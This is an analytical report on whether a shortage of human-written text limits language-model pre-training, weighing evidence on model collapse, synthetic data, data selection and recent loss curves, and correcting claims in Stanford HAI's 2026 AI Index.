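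Schaeffer and colleagues then weighted the studies by how closely they resembled real pre-training, in which datasets grow, filtering improves and synthetic data is added to human data. They concluded that error on real data will not rise catastrophically or without limit. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but could not tell how many or how fast, and thought scaling laws might change. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had worked on the accumulation study, so the paper is partly a defence of their own results.

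Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about timing is less convincing. In a simple model of word frequencies, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They calculated that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But total collapse means that only one word is left. Rare words disappear far sooner, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect models to lose rare cases.

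### What critics of accumulation reply

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) accepts that accumulation keeps error bounded but objects that this is too low a standard. It argues that a fixed set of real data only mitigates the decline, because later models level off at a lower quality than the first. The regression result supports this, since its error was 64% above the starting point. According to the paper, preventing the decline normally takes information from outside the loop, such as fresh real data or a verifier that rejects bad samples. It proposes a training method intended to work without either.

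Dohmatob and colleagues go further, arguing that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data" (as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues) unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites this as a robust negative result. Their standard is stricter because it compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on real data alone. A developer who has run out of human text can't choose more real data instead, and needs to know whether the mixture is better than the human text already in hand.

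Recent work has not settled the question. *Context Collapse* (2026), a literature survey, concludes that collapse is real and has significant implications for scaling. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), published two months later, notes that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be less severe in realistic training. It studies a separate process, in which a single model repeatedly rewrites its own output without being retrained, and finds nothing to rule out an increase in the variety of sentences. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* treats collapse as a shift from generalization to memorization, in which models increasingly reproduce their training examples.

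Most of the experiments train a model on its own output or that of its direct predecessor, but the AI-generated text on the web comes from many companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this case, and the researchers found little earlier work on its long-term effects.

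## Can synthetic data or better selection of data make up for a shortage of text?

The evidence so far suggests that synthetic data and better data selection can partly make up for a shortage of text. Small models learn faster from a mix of web text and AI-written text than from web text alone, and better selection has made training much cheaper. But nobody has shown publicly that either can replace human writing in training the largest models. Stanford HAI similarly wrote in the 2026 AI Index that there is "still no definitive evidence" that synthetic data can fully offset a shortage in pre-training. That conclusion is reasonable, but the editors misreport some of the studies they cite for it.

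### Mixing synthetic text with web text

Stanford HAI writes that combining real and synthetic data can make training five to ten times faster, "without surpassing real data in final model performance". The figure comes from an experiment at Meta, described in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral generated three kinds of synthetic text: web pages reworded in clear, encyclopedia-like English, web pages reworded as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. The researchers trained models on each kind alone, on web text alone and on mixtures, then measured the models' loss on English text from other sources.

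On the larger datasets, models trained on a mixture of one third reworded pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss with a tenth to a fifth of the training needed with web text alone.

This leaves out the computation needed to write the synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations for each token it writes, while training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 6 billion. For a 1-billion-parameter model, generating the text would cancel nearly half the gain. For a model hundreds of times larger, the extra computation would hardly matter, because the generator can stay small. Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter generator was no more useful than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and sometimes less useful.

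The second half of Stanford HAI's sentence contradicts the study. Kang and colleagues fitted their results to a standard scaling formula,

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, which leaves E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Every mixture had a lower estimated E than web text alone, and the lowest belonged to the mixture with one third encyclopedia-style text. If the formula holds, models trained on these mixtures would end up better as well as getting there sooner.

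Stanford HAI's wording does fit the models trained only on synthetic text. Reworded pages alone did no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone did clearly worse. The editors may have applied that result to the mixtures too.

The study is still weak evidence that synthetic text can beat good human text, because its web text was unfiltered. Rewording a messy page into clear English partly substitutes for filtering, as the team acknowledges, and commercial developers already filter heavily. Raising the share of synthetic text from a third to two thirds helped slightly when the dataset grew but hurt slightly when the model grew. The best share of reworded text settled at around 30%.

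Suppose that datasets double every eight months. If developers made a third of each dataset synthetic, the human text would last about five months longer. If the full speed-up also held for the largest models, they could reach a given loss with between a seventh and a fifteenth as much human text, which would make it last two to two and a half years longer. That second estimate is probably too high, because Epoch AI already allowed for filtering when it estimated the stock of text, so part of the benefit may be counted twice.

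Kang and colleagues trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so they did not test for model collapse over repeated rounds. In that generation, reworded text caused no decline, but textbook-style text caused some of the damage that theorists of collapse had predicted. Microsoft has nonetheless used textbook-style text to pre-train its Phi models. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's researchers credit the method with better reasoning but acknowledge weaker factual knowledge and more invented answers.

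### What SynthLLM measured

Stanford HAI also mistakenly cites SynthLLM as a family of models "trained entirely on synthetic data" that achieves strong results but trails the leading models. SynthLLM is a method for writing mathematics problems, which Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) used in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* to fine-tune Llama models that Meta had already pre-trained. This is post-training, although their abstract could mislead readers by calling synthetic data an alternative to "organic pre-training corpora".

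The team began with about 520,000 mathematical web pages. A language model extracted topics and concepts from them, such as the arc length of a curve, and combined the concepts into new questions. In the most elaborate version, a program linked concepts that appeared on the same page and drew combinations from across the whole collection. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, wrote the answers. This produced 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens.

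Error on MATH, a test of competition-style problems, fell along a predictable curve as the team added examples:

error = B/(P + D^β) + E.

Here D is the number of synthetic tokens, β sets how quickly the error falls as tokens are added, and E is the error that remains however many are added. P represents the relevant mathematics the model learned in pre-training. Without P, the formula gives an infinite error before fine-tuning starts, and it fitted the results poorly.

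The team then used the curve to predict accuracy on much larger datasets.

| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 10 billion | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues estimate that diminishing returns set in at about 300 billion tokens, which is 67 times more than they tested. In the last two rows, the smaller model is predicted to overtake the larger one, which is a reason to distrust predictions that far out. Both models started from the same pre-trained family and learned from the same examples, so the reversal is more likely a flaw in the fitted curves than a real advantage of smaller models.

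In another of their tests, which is more relevant to a shortage, they generated more and more questions from only 2,000 pages. Rewording existing questions soon stopped helping, but recombining concepts was still improving the model at 150 questions per page. A fixed amount of human text can therefore yield much more training material than it first appears to contain, at least in mathematics. But some of the benefit came from the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and a developer already training the strongest model has no stronger one to write them.

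### Why synthetic data works better in post-training

Stanford HAI is more positive about synthetic data in post-training, and cites research showing that it improves reasoning, reinforcement learning and the handling of long documents. One reason is that a program can check the answers to many of these tasks. A developer can have a model solve a mathematics problem many times and keep only the solutions that reach the known answer, or run generated code against tests and discard whatever fails. These checks add information that the model didn't supply, so they can keep the model's mistakes out of the next model.

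This can work even when the model is usually wrong. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct solution to train on. A problem it never solves yields no correct solutions, and a check of the final answer can let through faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. General prose is harder, because no program can reliably tell whether an essay is insightful or a biography is accurate.

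Synthetic data can be useful even when nobody has checked it. Qin and colleagues did not verify their synthetic answers, but the 8-billion-parameter model they trained on them scored 71.3% on MATH, compared with 48.9% for Meta's own fine-tuned version. They expected verification to improve the data further.

Maslej's other example of success, health, is weak evidence about language models. The gains in the 2025 Index came from classifiers trained on clinical data to sort cases into categories. Synthetic patient records can help such a model when real ones are scarce, but a classifier doesn't have to learn the range of facts and styles that a language model learns from general text.

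### Does better selection reduce the need for text?

Stanford HAI argues that debates about running out of data overlook how much developers gain from improving the data they have. Its main example is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In one of the chapter's highlights, Stanford HAI claims that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, through "pruning, deduplication, and curation alone".

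The chart doesn't support this. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, Olmo scored 78.1%, while four leading models scored between 91.3% and 95.7%, so Olmo got between two and a half and five times as many answers wrong. (The chart labels one of the four Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which is probably a mistake for a later Gemini.) "Alone" is also wrong, because the Think version had further training in step-by-step reasoning, the skill a mathematics competition tests. In any case, a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily need less training text.

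Patel and Han (2026) make a stronger case for selection in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were largely independent.

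Patel and Han's experiment measures the value of better text when there is plenty of it. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, for which a compute-optimal dataset has about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset, at about 9 billion tokens, was big enough. A developer short of text faces a trade-off, because strict filtering improves the average page but leaves fewer pages. Patel and Han point out that a large model would then have to train on the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results than a bigger dataset of lower average quality. They also suspect that large models can extract what is useful from poor text, so selection matters less for them. They did not test synthetic data, but they note that if its benefits prove limited, the main source of progress in pre-training will stall.

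The startup Magic reports a larger gain from combining many changes. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. Magic measured this by loss on private code and recent research papers that it had kept out of training. It credits dozens of changes to the model's design, training method and data selection, but doesn't separate their effects or give the size of its dataset. If the run was compute-optimal, it would have needed about 0.7 trillion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 33 trillion.

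That would be a large saving, but Magic is building a model for coding and AI research, and deliberately gave less priority to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people, which a general-purpose chatbot also has to cover. Selection of this kind works best for developers who know what they want the model to be good at.

### AI-written articles on the web

Selection is also getting harder because the new web pages that developers collect now include a lot of AI-written text. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated that AI wrote about 52% of new online articles in early 2025. Stanford HAI cites this estimate but describes it as a share of all new "online content", which would also include forum posts and comments.

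Any method of detecting AI writing makes mistakes, and Graphite's estimate is only slightly above half, so such mistakes could account for the apparent majority of AI-written articles. If Graphite wrongly flagged 4% of human-written articles and caught every AI-written one, the true share would be just under 50%. Articles that a person drafted and a model edited don't fit clearly into either category.

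Even if the estimate is right, it hardly changes when text will run out. Epoch AI expects the stock to grow by at most 10% a year, so discarding half of the new text would slow that growth to about 5%, and the older human writing would still be there. The problem is greater for models that need to learn about recent events, because recent pages are the most likely to contain unchecked synthetic text.

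### Has a shortage of text slowed pre-training?

The most direct evidence is how well new models predict text. The team behind GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in 2025, thinks of pre-training as compression and prefers to measure progress by loss rather than benchmark scores, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

OpenAI published its own record of that measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards. OpenAI's figures show how well each base model, before any post-training, predicts a fixed set of the company's own code that was kept out of training.

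The unit is log-perplexity, another name for the usual test loss. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that you calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct next token, then averaging the results. Taiwan's 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% for the correct token.

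Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the results for models released since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

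The slow period looks like what a shortage of text might produce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception.

But the supply of human text did not jump in 2026, so a shortage can't explain both the slow period and the fast one. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with much more compute. gw treats this as the leading explanation, not an established fact. It fits the timing well and doesn't require any change in the data.

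It is also possible that OpenAI did run short of good text but made up for it with synthetic data or better selection. Patel and Han assume that the leading companies use synthetic data widely. The chart can't show whether this happened, because it plots loss against time, and more compute, better methods and better data would all bend the line in the same direction. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would at least separate the effect of compute from the other two.

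The choice of test text also matters. Code is only part of what a language model reads, and a developer can lower a model's loss on code by adding more code to the training data. Raschka mentions this sort of adjustment as a likely source of future gains. Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. Neither problem is likely to explain a sharp improvement that began in 2026, but a fall in loss on code is weak evidence of how well the models are learning history or law.

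Anthropic, like OpenAI, is still making progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

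Developers who disclose their dataset sizes still use far less text than is available. Magic's comparison lists 15.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 20 trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The largest is about 11% of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of text. It is also only about twice what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, so these disclosed datasets have grown much more slowly than Epoch AI projected.
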